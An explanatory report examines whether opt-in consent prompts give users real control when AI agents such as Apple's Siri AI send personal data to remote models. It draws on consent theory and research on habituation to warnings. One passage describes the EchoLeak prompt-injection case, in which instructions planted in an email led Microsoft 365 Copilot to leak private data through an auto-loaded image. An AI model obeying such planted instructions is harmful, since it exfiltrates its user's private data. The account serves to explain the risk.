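# Can opt-in consent control when AI agents send personal data to remote models?

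## How an assistant's data reaches a remote model, and where the user is asked

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as mail, files, a browser and other online services, to carry out a task for a user. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which works with what the user types, an agent fetches material itself, and much of that material is personal. The model that reads it may run on the user's own phone or computer, or it may be a remote model, which runs on a server. If the model is remote, the user's data has to leave the device to reach it.

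Many assistants ask for permission before they send data out, either with a switch during setup or with an on-screen question at the moment of sending. This is opt-in consent, which means the default is "no" and the user must act to give permission. How much control it gives the user depends first on where the data goes and when the system asks, and both differ between features, even on the same phone.

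Suppose a user asks her assistant to read a hospital letter in her mail and draft a message to her employer about time off. The letter gives the date of an operation, the diagnosis, the surgeon's name and advice to stay off work for two weeks. The assistant has to find the letter, and the model has to read all of it to work out the dates, even though her employer needs only the dates.

In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant that searches a user's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen, drafts emails and acts inside apps. According to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Siri planned a party for a football match at the launch event. It took the schedule from the web, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's message history and drafted an invitation for a group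 chat, without the user touching an app.

Apple released Siri AI to the public in September with iOS 27, as an optional beta. At first, it is available in English but, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, not on iPhones in the EU. Enabling it also merges Siri with Spotlight, the phone's search box, as Klosowski (2026) points out in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access in iOS 27*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Someone who pulls down the screen to look for a contact then invokes Siri too.

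### Why the data leaves the phone

The main reason is the size of the models. Apple built five models with Google for this generation of its software, and two of them run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The larger has 20 billion, too many for a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps the model in flash storage and uses 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Only Apple's more powerful devices can run it.

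The other three models run on servers. One does general work, one makes images, and the third, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles the most demanding uses, such as complex reasoning and what Apple calls "agentic tool use". Scientific American relays a Bloomberg report that the largest model derives from a version of Google's Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, sixty times as many as the biggest model on the phone. In Apple's tests, satisfaction with Cloud Pro's responses was higher than with the general server model's, by roughly 10% for text and 14% for questions about images. Apple did not publish a direct comparison of phone and server models alongside these figures, which would show what a user gains by sending data off the phone.

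There are other reasons too. Some requests need current information from the web, and some need a service that only another company offers.

The system, not the user, picks the model. In Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said the aim is to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay. He did not mention the sensitivity of the data. Reading a hospital letter and acting on it involves tools and several steps of reasoning, so it is a likely candidate for the largest model.

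### Data boundaries

For privacy, the distance that data travels matters less than who can read it at the other end. A data boundary is a line beyond which different people or organisations can read, keep or use the data. A crossing is one transfer of a user's data over such a line. Some common ones:

- From the device to its vendor. The older Siri, which remains on phones without Siri AI, is an example. In the February 2026 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the company reserves the right to keep transcripts of requests for up to two years, under a random identifier. It keeps the audio only if the user has separately opted in.
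- From the vendor to another company. This happens when Siri passes a question to ChatGPT, which belongs to OpenAI.
- From a private account to a public site or a stranger. Scientific American recounts a case from 2025, when researchers at the firm Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with instructions planted in it. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something unrelated, Copilot carried out the instructions, and private data left by way of an image that the software loaded on its own. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

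EchoLeak is a case of prompt injection, in which an agent reads content with hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. Nobody asks the user about this kind of data transfer, because neither the user nor the vendor intended it.

Information from the hospital letter may leave the user's device several times during one short task. She is sure to notice only the last time, when she sends the finished message to her employer.

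Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its server system for AI requests, so that the servers do not keep the data and nobody, including Apple, can read it. If the design works, a letter sent to PCC leaves the phone without crossing a data boundary, because it gains no new reader. The user could not tell from the screen if the design had failed and the letter had crossed one. Some information about the request reaches Apple either way. Apple states in its privacy notice for Apple Intelligence, the brand name for its AI features, that it may collect the approximate size of a request, the features involved and the time taken, but none of the content.

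### Four forms of asking

Systems obtain permission in four main ways, which differ in when the question comes and in who raises it.

- A setup switch turns on a whole feature. The user answers before she has made any request, and perhaps months before the hospital writes to her.
- A standing grant is permission that the user gives once and that covers later crossings until she withdraws it. "Always allow" is a typical label.
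- A per-request prompt is a question that the system puts to the user before each crossing.
- An explicit request comes from the user. She names the recipient herself ("ask ChatGPT to..."), so that the instruction and the permission are one act.

The categories can overlap. A setup switch works as a standing grant if the system asks nothing further once the feature is on.

Under Apple's February notice for the older Siri, using Siri counts as agreeing to the transmission and processing that the notice describes. This is weaker than any of the above, and it is hard to call opt-in consent because the user takes no action whose purpose is to give permission.

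### Apple's routes in iOS 27

A request on an iPhone with iOS 27 can take one of five routes. The middle column gives the position as Apple describes it.

| Route | Who else can read or keep the content | What the phone asks, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the device | Nobody | Nothing once the feature is on |
| PCC on Apple's servers | Nobody | Nothing once the feature is on |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Nobody, though Google hosts the machines | Nothing once the feature is on |
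| Features that Apple labels as running on Google Cloud | Google, which must not train on the data or, unless the law requires it, store it | A prompt at the time of use, which the user can accept once or for good |
| ChatGPT extension | OpenAI, on terms that depend on whether the user has signed in | A setup switch, then an explicit request each time (Siri AI) or a confirmation that the user can turn off (without Siri AI) |

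**PCC.** In its Apple Intelligence notice, which is dated 14 September 2026 and so covers the released version, Apple writes that its software "may send your request" to PCC when a task needs more computing power than the device has. The notice describes no prompt at that point. Users can turn on the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report in the privacy settings and export a file of the requests that left the device. This log lets them check requests afterwards but not refuse them, and it records nothing until they turn it on.

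Users also could not keep the feature while declining the servers, at least during the beta. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer site, someone asked whether organisations could allow Apple Intelligence to run only on the device. An Apple product manager replied that Apple provides no way to do this. Administrators could turn off individual features that may use PCC or an outside company, and Apple promised further controls for Siri AI in later betas.

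Until this year, PCC ran only in Apple's own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June, announced its extension to machines in Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, which Cloud Pro handles. Apple promises to hold these machines to the same core requirements. It keeps control of the software, and its devices will trust only software that it has cryptographically approved. Not all the protections were in place at the start. Apple planned to add them gradually over the summer test period, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* also noted.

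The user sees the same screen whichever company's building the data goes to. The September notice describes PCC but doesn't mention Google, and the user isn't asked about the difference.

**The Google Cloud prompt.** Some features do show users Google's name. On 6 July 2026, 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* reported a new prompt that asks permission before data goes to Google Cloud. It appeared when people generated shapes in iWork, Apple's office suite, on iOS 26, and in similar features of the drawing app Freeform on the iOS 27 beta. A day later, Cult of Mac's *Apple just added a Google Cloud warning for your iPhone’s AI features* added that users could accept once or choose to always allow, so they can give standing permission the first time the prompt appears.

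The July reports disagreed about whether these requests run inside PCC. 9to5Mac discussed the prompt alongside Apple's announcement about PCC on Google Cloud but did not say whether the two were connected. The Eastleigh Voice's *Apple introduces new privacy warning for AI features using Google Cloud* assumed that the PCC protections applied. Cult of Mac said the prompt had nothing to do with Siri AI or PCC.

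Later evidence favours Cult of Mac's account. Apple's *Pages & Privacy* notice of 17 November 2026, which covers its word processor, describes Google Cloud as a third party in the same terms as OpenAI. The third party receives the request, attachments such as the contents of a document, and details like the time zone, country and type of device. Apple hides the user's IP address but passes on a general location, partly so that the recipient can prevent fraud. The recipient "must not" train on the information and must not store it unless the law requires. These are rules for a company that can read the data, whereas PCC, which the notice never mentions, is meant to make reading it impossible. The most likely explanation is that Apple uses Google Cloud in two ways, one within PCC and one outside it, and that the prompt belongs to the second. However, Apple does not say this plainly, and the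 notice covers Pages, not Freeform. The notice also says only that each feature will indicate that a third party powers it, so the evidence for the "always allow" option comes from the July reports.

Someone who asks for a drawing of a sailing boat may be asked about Google Cloud, while someone who asks Siri AI to read a hospital letter is not, even if the letter goes to a machine in a Google data centre. Apple's reason is that, by its account, Google can read the first request but not the second. Whether the prompt appears therefore depends on who can read the data, regardless of how sensitive it is. A user who has seen the prompt once could easily conclude that her phone will always show it before sending anything to Google.

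According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, the ChatGPT extension is off by default, and nothing goes to ChatGPT until the user enables it. After that, the process depends on the version of Siri.

Without Siri AI, Siri can suggest ChatGPT in response to a request, and the phone asks before it shares anything. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* explains that users can turn off a setting named Confirm Requests, which replaces the prompt for each request with standing permission. On iOS 26, a request that began with "Ask ChatGPT" also went through without confirmation, but the phone still asked before it sent photos or files. It would therefore have asked before sending a hospital letter as a file, but presumably not if the user had typed the letter's text into the request.

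With Siri AI, the user cannot turn confirmation off. According to Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*, people must ask for ChatGPT before a prompt, photo or file goes to it, and OpenAI gives the same instruction for phones. It is not entirely clear from the two companies' instructions whether the spoken request counts as the confirmation or a further one follows. Either way, the user now initiates the process instead of the system. For the hospital letter, she would have to decide that she wanted ChatGPT to read it, and say so.

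The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* reported in June that OpenAI was preparing possible legal action over its 2024 agreement with Apple. One of its complaints was that users had to invoke ChatGPT by name, which it believed left it with fewer subscribers. If OpenAI is right, fewer requests reach ChatGPT when people have to think of it themselves than when the phone suggests it.

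Even when a user explicitly asks for ChatGPT, her request doesn't specify all the terms on which OpenAI handles her data. If she has no ChatGPT account connected, OpenAI must not train on her request, or store it unless the law requires. If she has signed in, her ChatGPT settings and OpenAI's own policies apply. Apple stated in a 2025 version of its notice on the extension that OpenAI may then log requests and attachments and use them for training. She chooses whether to connect an account once, on a settings screen, and that choice applies to every later "ask ChatGPT" request.

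The setup switch may not control all access to ChatGPT through Siri. During the iOS 27 beta, 9to5Mac found that people could select ChatGPT inside the Siri app whether or not they had enabled the extension. The selection reverted to Siri when they reopened the app. Selecting ChatGPT from a menu is still an explicit request, but a user who had left the switch off might reasonably have thought that this blocked ChatGPT in Siri entirely.

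### An Android comparison

Google's Gemini, the main assistant on Android phones, involves fewer companies. Google develops the operating system, the assistant and the model, so a request to a remote model goes only from the user's device to Google. The user isn't asked about sharing data with a second AI company because no second company receives it.

The two systems look more alike when an assistant handles messages for another app. Before Siri AI existed, EFF found that when someone dictated a WhatsApp message through Siri, the text and the recipient's phone number went to Apple's servers as well as to WhatsApp. It described Google's handling of speech-to-text prompts as similar. According to EFF, Apple claims not to store such a transcript unless the user has opted in to a programme for improving Siri. However, Apple's February 2026 notice requires that opt-in only for keeping Siri's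 audio and allows the company to keep transcripts without it. In both systems, a sender who is thinking about messaging a friend can easily overlook the company that turns her speech into text.

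## What a consent prompt must do to give informed control

A user who taps "Allow" without realising that a second company will receive her words has still given opt-in consent, because she took the required action. It is harder to say whether she has given informed consent. That idea and its most careful definition come from medicine, where doctors and researchers have to ask people before operating on them or enrolling them in trials.

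### Two meanings of informed consent

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two senses of informed consent. A person gives autonomous authorisation if she substantially understands the proposal, nobody else substantially controls her decision, and she intentionally authorises someone to go ahead. Effective consent is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, which might require a signature, a witness or a one-day wait.

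Autonomous consent and effective consent can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a 19-year-old student who, after detailed talks with the transplant team, agrees to give her twin sister a kidney. Her decision is autonomous but not effective, because the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is 21. For the reverse case, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form is valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

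Authorising an act also takes more than going along with it. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who submits to a doctor's orders with a child who submits to a school principal's spanking without giving permission for it. A person who authorises an act uses their own authority to give someone else the right to do it, and accepts some responsibility for the result. Someone who taps a pop-up only to clear the screen hasn't given that right or accepted that responsibility.

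Autonomous authorisation requires understanding, but its definition does not require disclosure. A surgeon who needs an operation may already understand it without an explanation. Equally, a long explanation of where data goes is not enough if the user still misunderstands.

Some philosophers doubt that the two meanings of consent are so separate. *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* argues, against Faden and Beauchamp, that legally valid consent amounts to a claim that the person decided autonomously. If that is right, a rule that accepts a careless click as consent falsely assumes that the person who clicked decided autonomously.

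### The definition in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, tries to bring its rules close to autonomous authorisation. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", which the person gives by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, sets out how regulators read several of these terms:

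- **Specific** means a separate opt-in for each purpose.
- **Informed** means, at a minimum, that people know who controls the data, what type of data it is, what it is for, that they can withdraw and, where relevant, that a machine will make decisions with it. Solove objects that none of this tells them how likely the data is to harm them.
- **Unambiguous** rules out silence and boxes that the company has already ticked.

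Article 7 also requires the company to be able to prove that the person consented, to keep the request separate from other matters, and to word it plainly. Anyone judging whether consent was free must consider whether the company made a service conditional on consent to use data that the service does not need. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, but it does not make earlier processing unlawful.

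Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data under the GDPR. A company can also rely on others, such as a contract with the person or its own legitimate interests. Sending personal data to a remote model can therefore be lawful in the EU without a consent prompt.

Even under these strict rules, regulators can more easily check what a screen displayed and which button a person pressed than what that person understood. Consent that passes their checks may still not be autonomous authorisation.

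### Notices, terms and permissions

A notice gives people information without asking them to decide anything. In the US, companies often post a notice and then treat anyone who keeps using the service, or who fails to opt out, as having agreed. Solove calls this approach "notice-and-choice" and rejects it because inaction doesn't signal consent. Apple's notice for the older Siri likewise treats using Siri as agreement. Notices can still be useful in other ways, as Susser (2019) argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*. For instance, the US Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that broke promises in their notices.

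Accepting terms is a step in making a contract. Solove describes a debate among contract lawyers over whether agreement depends on a person's state of mind or on outward signs such as a click. Outward signs are far more practical, since few online contracts would be valid if that depended on what each customer had understood. But a customer may accept a warranty disclaimer, an arbitration clause and a use of data with one click, so the click reveals little about what the customer thought of any of them.

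In computer security, a permission is a setting that determines what a program can do. The operating system checks whether the assistant has access to mail, but not who granted that access or why. The person who granted it could have been an employer, or a child playing with the phone. Permission to read a message also does not by itself limit where the assistant may send it afterwards.

### Five conditions

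A consent prompt gives a user informed control over a crossing only if all of these hold:

1. She notices the prompt and recognises it as a decision.
2. She understands which data would go, to whom and for what purpose.
3. She is free to refuse.
4. Her answer covers the transfer that follows.
5. The system enforces her answer, and she can withdraw it.

A prompt must meet every condition to give informed control. The first three come from the definition of autonomous authorisation. The fourth is needed because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person always consents to an act "under a certain description", so agreeing to one act does not authorise a different one. The last condition goes beyond consent, which is given at a single moment, because control has to last for as long as someone can use the data.

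Medical ethics also requires competence, the ability to make the decision. The five conditions rest on the assumption that the user is competent, which is reasonable for the adult with the hospital letter but not for a young child with a phone.

All five conditions must hold together, so small failure rates compound. If each condition held in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones held, all five would hold in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

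Suppose the assistant shows the user a prompt before it sends the hospital letter to ChatGPT. She reads the prompt, knows that OpenAI will receive the whole letter, and allows the transfer, although she could easily write to her employer herself. She has informed control if the phone sends that letter once, for that task, and she can have the copy deleted later.

A consent prompt must also get the user's attention. If it looks like a dozen others she has dismissed that day, she may tap "Allow" before reading it. She then hasn't made a decision, even if she would have understood every word and could have refused without losing anything.

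Or she reads the prompt carefully but misunderstands it. She thinks the assistant will send only the dates, but it also sends the diagnosis and the surgeon's name, so she hasn't agreed to the transfer that takes place.

She is not free to refuse if the phone responds by cutting off the assistant's access to her mail altogether. She would then say yes to keep a feature that has nothing to do with this letter. But if the phone cannot draft the message without a remote model, she loses only the draft by refusing, which is a consequence of her choice and does not put improper pressure on her.

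In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta's users must be able to refuse data uses that the service does not need without giving up the service, though Meta may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for a version without those uses (Guggenberger, 2024, *Consent as Friction*).

Consent fails on scope when she approves the letter but the assistant attaches the whole email thread, including a message from her sister about an illness in the family. A standing grant can cause the same problem over time. If she chooses "always allow" while asking for a drawing of a sailing boat, months later that grant might cover a medical letter she had no reason to foresee.

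Finally, the letter might be sent even if she refuses, because of a software fault or an instruction hidden in another email. If she agrees but turns the setting off a week later, that stops new transfers, but the copy stays on the server. Withdrawal has limits even in a well-run system, because an employer who has learned of a diagnosis can't be made to forget it.

If the phone kept a log of the user's answers, it would record "user allowed the transfer" both when her consent was valid and when it failed on attention, understanding, freedom or scope.

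### The case against consent

Many scholars doubt that consent can protect personal data. Levinson and Pozen find in *Disconsents* (2026) that US law has come to rely more on consent while doubts about it have grown. Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy law scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves". Most of their criticism concerns websites and privacy policies, so not all of it applies to AI agents.

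Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum's *On Notice* (2009) examined notice and consent in advertising based on people's online behaviour. Their later work, which Solove quotes, describes a "transparency paradox", one of the best-known objections to notice and consent. A short notice leaves out details that people need, while a complete one "would overwhelm even savvy users", partly because data practices keep changing. A prompt about a single letter avoids some of this problem because it can name one document and one recipient, but it is no better at explaining what the recipient might do with the letter later.

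Barocas and Nissenbaum's *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014) also points out that one person's consent can expose other people. Its example is the American retailer Target, which studied the purchases of customers it knew to be pregnant and could then identify pregnancy in others who had told it nothing. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", since a few willing people make the choice for everyone else. An agent that reads mail exposes people more directly. The hospital letter names a surgeon and the email thread describes a sister's illness, but only the phone's owner sees a prompt.

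Bougiakiotis (2026), in *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, goes further and rejects the assumption that sharing data mainly concerns the person who shares it. If this is correct, a prompt could meet all five conditions and still give no control to other people with a stake in the answer, such as the user's sister, because the conditions cover only the user's control over her own data.

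The number of decisions is another problem. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) uses "privacy self-management" to mean that the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. Solove writes that people face too many organisations to deal with each one separately, and that much of the harm comes from pieces of data that different organisations combine over time. The hospital letter might reveal little more than a date to someone who already knows about the operation. Combined with pharmacy orders and a calendar, it could reveal how the illness is progressing, but even a user who answered every prompt carefully would see only one piece at a time.

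*Murky Consent* extends the criticism to opt-in consent. Solove considers it much better than notice-and-choice, but thinks it becomes unworkable as requests multiply and people stop considering them. Even after more than 25 years of studying privacy, Solove reports being unable to decide with confidence whether to use a smart doorbell or a home assistant. Opt-in consent may also encourage companies to use data more aggressively, because a recorded "yes" gives them better legal cover than silence.

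*The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (Richards and Hartzog, 2019) describes three kinds of defective consent: unwitting, coerced and incapacitated. These correspond roughly to failures of understanding, freedom and competence. Richards and Hartzog argue that digital consent is most valid when people face the choice rarely, can easily imagine the harm, and have a reason to take the decision seriously.

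An agent's prompts seem to meet these tests only in part. A user can easily picture her employer learning her diagnosis, but she can much less easily picture what might follow from a copy on a server. She has good reason to think hard about a request to send a medical letter, but little reason to think about the tenth routine request of the day. The prompts seem least likely to meet the test that choices be rare, because an agent can send data to a remote model several times in one task. So the complexity of privacy policies is a weaker objection to prompts for single transfers than to consent on websites, but the number of requests is probably a stronger one.

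### Replies in defence of consent

Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, agree that most existing consent is an illusion, but they propose a legal standard of "demonstrably informed consent", under which a company would have to produce reliable evidence that a person understood the important terms. They point out that employers already test comprehension in online training courses, so testing it need not be expensive.

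Such a test would bring effective consent much closer to autonomous authorisation. It seems better suited to a setup switch, which people see once, than to a prompt that interrupts every task, because few users would put up with a test before each email. But a test given only at setup could not cover the details of a letter that had yet to arrive.

Another reply is that critics demand more understanding than consent requires. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a limited waiver. Ordinarily, other people have a duty not to read the user's medical letters. Her consent waives that duty for one recipient and one purpose, and every other duty stays in force. She has to understand which protection she is giving up, but not everything a privacy engineer knows about the server.

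According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manson and O'Neill see consent largely as a safeguard against abuses such as deceit and coercion. On this view, people need ready access to information about the risks if they come to suspect abuse, but they don't need a full account in advance. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, a related 2011 article, challenges the idea that consent is valid only if it amounts to autonomous authorisation. The encyclopedia reports that the model's defenders think researchers who treat a volunteer fairly can rely on her agreement even if she poorly understood what she was agreeing to.

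The encyclopedia also gives an objection. A doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk ought to explain it again, even if the first explanation was honest and clear. The aim of preventing abuse cannot explain that duty, because there was no abuse. Defenders can answer that consent has more than one purpose. Still, the example suggests that a developer who learns that users regularly misread an assistant's prompt has a duty to change it, even if the wording is accurate.

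On the waiver account, understanding is easier to achieve, but scope and enforcement matter more. A user can safely consent without knowing the details of a server only if her waiver really is limited to this letter and this task.

Solove criticizes consent but stops short of abolishing it, because the government, rather than users, would then have to decide in advance when anyone may collect or share personal data. Some people are happy to exchange data for a discount or a free service. Two people with the same hospital letter may also have good reasons to answer differently, for example if one has already told her employer about the illness and the other is afraid of losing her job. A general rule could not easily account for such differences.

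As a compromise, Solove would let people consent but give their consent less power. Companies would have to use stronger forms of consent for greater risks, respect reasonable expectations, put users' interests before their own and avoid unreasonable risks. For example, if people would not reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, the company could not make this acceptable by adding a line to a notice or a box to tick.

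Respect for autonomy generally requires doctors to accept a competent patient's refusal of an operation, even if it results from a simple misunderstanding, as the encyclopedia notes. But consent based on the same mistake may not authorise them to operate. For personal data, this supports keeping "no" as the default. If a user refuses to send her letter because she has misunderstood the prompt, the system should still keep the letter where it is.

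### Legitimate transfers and unwanted transfers

Critics and defenders of consent often answer different questions. One is whether a click makes a transfer legitimate by giving the recipient a right to the data. The philosopher Heidi Hurd, whom Solove quotes, writes that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". The other is whether the prompt stops transfers the user does not want.

Whether a company asks fairly is a separate question from whether the user wants the transfer. If a company asks clearly and fairly, the user may still approve while thinking about something else. On the fair-transaction view, the transfer is legitimate because the company has done its part, but the user may not have wanted it. A misleading prompt may also get a yes from someone who would have agreed to an honest one. In that case the company obtained consent improperly, even though the transfer was not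 against that person's wishes.

Faden and Beauchamp consider one set of consent rules better than another, other things being equal, if it produces more autonomous authorisations and fewer errors, whether accepting consent that was not autonomous or rejecting consent that was. They see no rational way to fix a minimum percentage that every acceptable set must reach.

The same reasoning shows why a prompt's approval rate, the share of requests users approve, is a poor measure of control. Suppose an agent shows a user 100 prompts, and on reflection she would want 95 of the transfers. If she approves 95, she may have made the right choice every time, or she may have approved all 5 unwanted transfers, including the hospital letter, and refused 5 that she wanted. Her approval rate is 95% in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to find out which transfers she wanted independently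 of what she clicked.

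## Attention: how people respond to prompts they have seen many times

The first of the five conditions is that the user notices the prompt and realises she has a decision to make. By the time her assistant asks about the hospital letter, she may have tapped "Allow" on thirty similar prompts that week, mostly about routine things like calendar entries.

### Habituation, habit, fatigue and false alarms

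Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Someone who moves next to a railway line soon stops noticing the trains. In the same way, a user may see a familiar prompt but give it very little attention.

Causes other than habituation can produce the same quick tap. A habit is a learned routine that a situation triggers, so a user may tap the right-hand button whenever a box appears, even if she has seen the box clearly. Fatigue comes from the effort of deciding and weakens her judgement of any prompt late in the day, including one she has never seen before, while habituation affects prompts she has already seen and others that resemble them. She may also have sensibly decided, after fifty harmless prompts in a row, that the next one is not worth reading for ten seconds.

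The remedy for inattention depends on its cause. A new prompt design might regain a habituated user's attention, but a tired user needs fewer decisions, and a user who has learned to expect false alarms needs a system that raises fewer of them. The common term "approval fatigue" does not distinguish between these causes.

### What repetition does to the brain

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain habituation to warnings with a theory from neurobiology. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. The next time, the brain automatically compares what the person sees with that model. If they match, the brain suppresses its response, and the person relies on memory instead of looking again. Each repetition makes the model more stable. After a day without the warning, the model fades a little, so the next warning seems slightly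 new and attention partly recovers. Attention also rises when a warning looks different, because it no longer matches the model.

People habituate to prompts without deciding to. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) report in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that biologists have found habituation in every organism they have studied, down to single-celled protozoa. Habituation saves energy for things that matter to survival.

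To follow the process over time, the researchers scanned the brains of 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time each day for a working week. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked.

Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated the severity of any warnings. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day without changing. Another twenty appeared four times a day in different versions: with a symbol, on a red background, with a jiggling animation, or growing in size. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and twenty of those were new each day. The new images let the researchers distinguish habituation from tiredness, since a tired participant would respond less to new images too.

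Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell as the warnings repeated, and the 2017 paper describes a dramatic drop after only the second viewing. Participants' eyes also came to rest on fewer points of an image, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight early in the week, but by the fifth day the scans no longer showed a significant recovery. Changing the warnings' design slowed the decline but did not increase the overnight recovery.

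Vance and colleagues conclude in the earlier paper that habituation is automatic and not "willful carelessness". The evidence supports this for how people look at warnings. If habituation is automatic, telling users to pay more attention to prompts is unlikely to achieve much. But the participants were lying in a scanner with nothing at stake, saw far more warnings than anyone does in ordinary life, and had nothing to decide except how to rate the images. Someone may barely glance at a familiar warning and still refuse, because she recognises it and already knows what to do.

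### Three weeks of app permission warnings

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to see what people do, this time on the participants' own Android phones. Students downloaded three apps each weekday for three weeks and ranked them. The researchers had built the store that supplied the apps, but told the students they had no connection with it.

Before each download, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time, or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started. The researchers also warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

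This design avoids the main weakness of an approval rate, because the researchers knew the right answer to every risky warning and knew the students had learned it.

The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday. About a third of the warnings contained a risky permission. One group saw warnings that always looked the same, although the permissions in them changed from app to app. The other group saw warnings whose look changed each time, and the researchers introduced a new set of designs every four days.

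Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the three weeks, the group with the fixed design rejected only 55%, and the group with the changing design rejected 76%. The fixed-design group's rate fell this far even though it saw fewer than five warnings a day.

In a survey at the end, the students still rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for harmless ones. They were more likely to reject a risky app after a break of a day or more, which fits the overnight recovery in the scans.

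Vance and colleagues raise a rival explanation. Nothing bad ever happened to students who installed risky apps, so the students may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. False alarms cannot explain the gap of 21 percentage points between the two groups, because both had the same harmless experience and only the look of the warnings differed. They might still explain some of the decline in both groups, as might boredom with a daily chore.

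An important request often differs from a routine one only in the text of the prompt, and people seem particularly likely to miss changes in text after seeing a prompt many times. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people saw the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change at once, according to Vance and colleagues. In 2014, Bravo-Lillo's team compared four rates of exposure in a follow-up, and showing the box more often cut the share of people who noticed at once to about a third. If an assistant uses one standard box for every transfer, the user might not notice when "hospital letter" replaces "calendar entry".

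Habituation may also spread from one product to another. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a review of this research, cites a study in which people remembered earlier security warnings and applied them to other websites. Users may therefore dismiss even a new assistant's first prompt, out of a habit they formed in other apps.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

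If repetition always had this effect, people would ignore most browser warnings. Field data on this is more mixed than early laboratory studies, which suggested that they did. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome, and measured the clickthrough rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to carry on.

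| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL: the browser cannot confirm a secure connection to the right site | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning. The exception was Chrome's SSL warning, which users may have had good reason to ignore. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, but many SSL warnings came from badly configured websites rather than attacks. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research in which 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning. People seem to have learned from experience to dismiss the unreliable warnings more often, but Akhawe and Felt could not test this directly because they could not see which individual SSL warnings were false.

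The gap between the two browsers' clickthrough rates on SSL warnings has several likely causes. Firefox used sterner wording and a picture of a policeman. It also saved a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. Firefox would record one refusal and one clickthrough, a rate of 50%, and Chrome would record 90% for the same behaviour. Chrome also did not let people dismiss warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, which alone could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

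Chrome users dismissed 82% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common SSL error, but only 57% of those about an expired certificate, so at least some of them took in what the warning said. They also dismissed the more common warning faster, with half of the clickthroughs coming within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt interpret the speed as a sign of warning fatigue.

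*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a later redesign of Chrome's SSL warning that changed behaviour on a large scale. The redesign simplified the text, turned the safe choice into a bright blue button and hid the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". The share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62% after the release and was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

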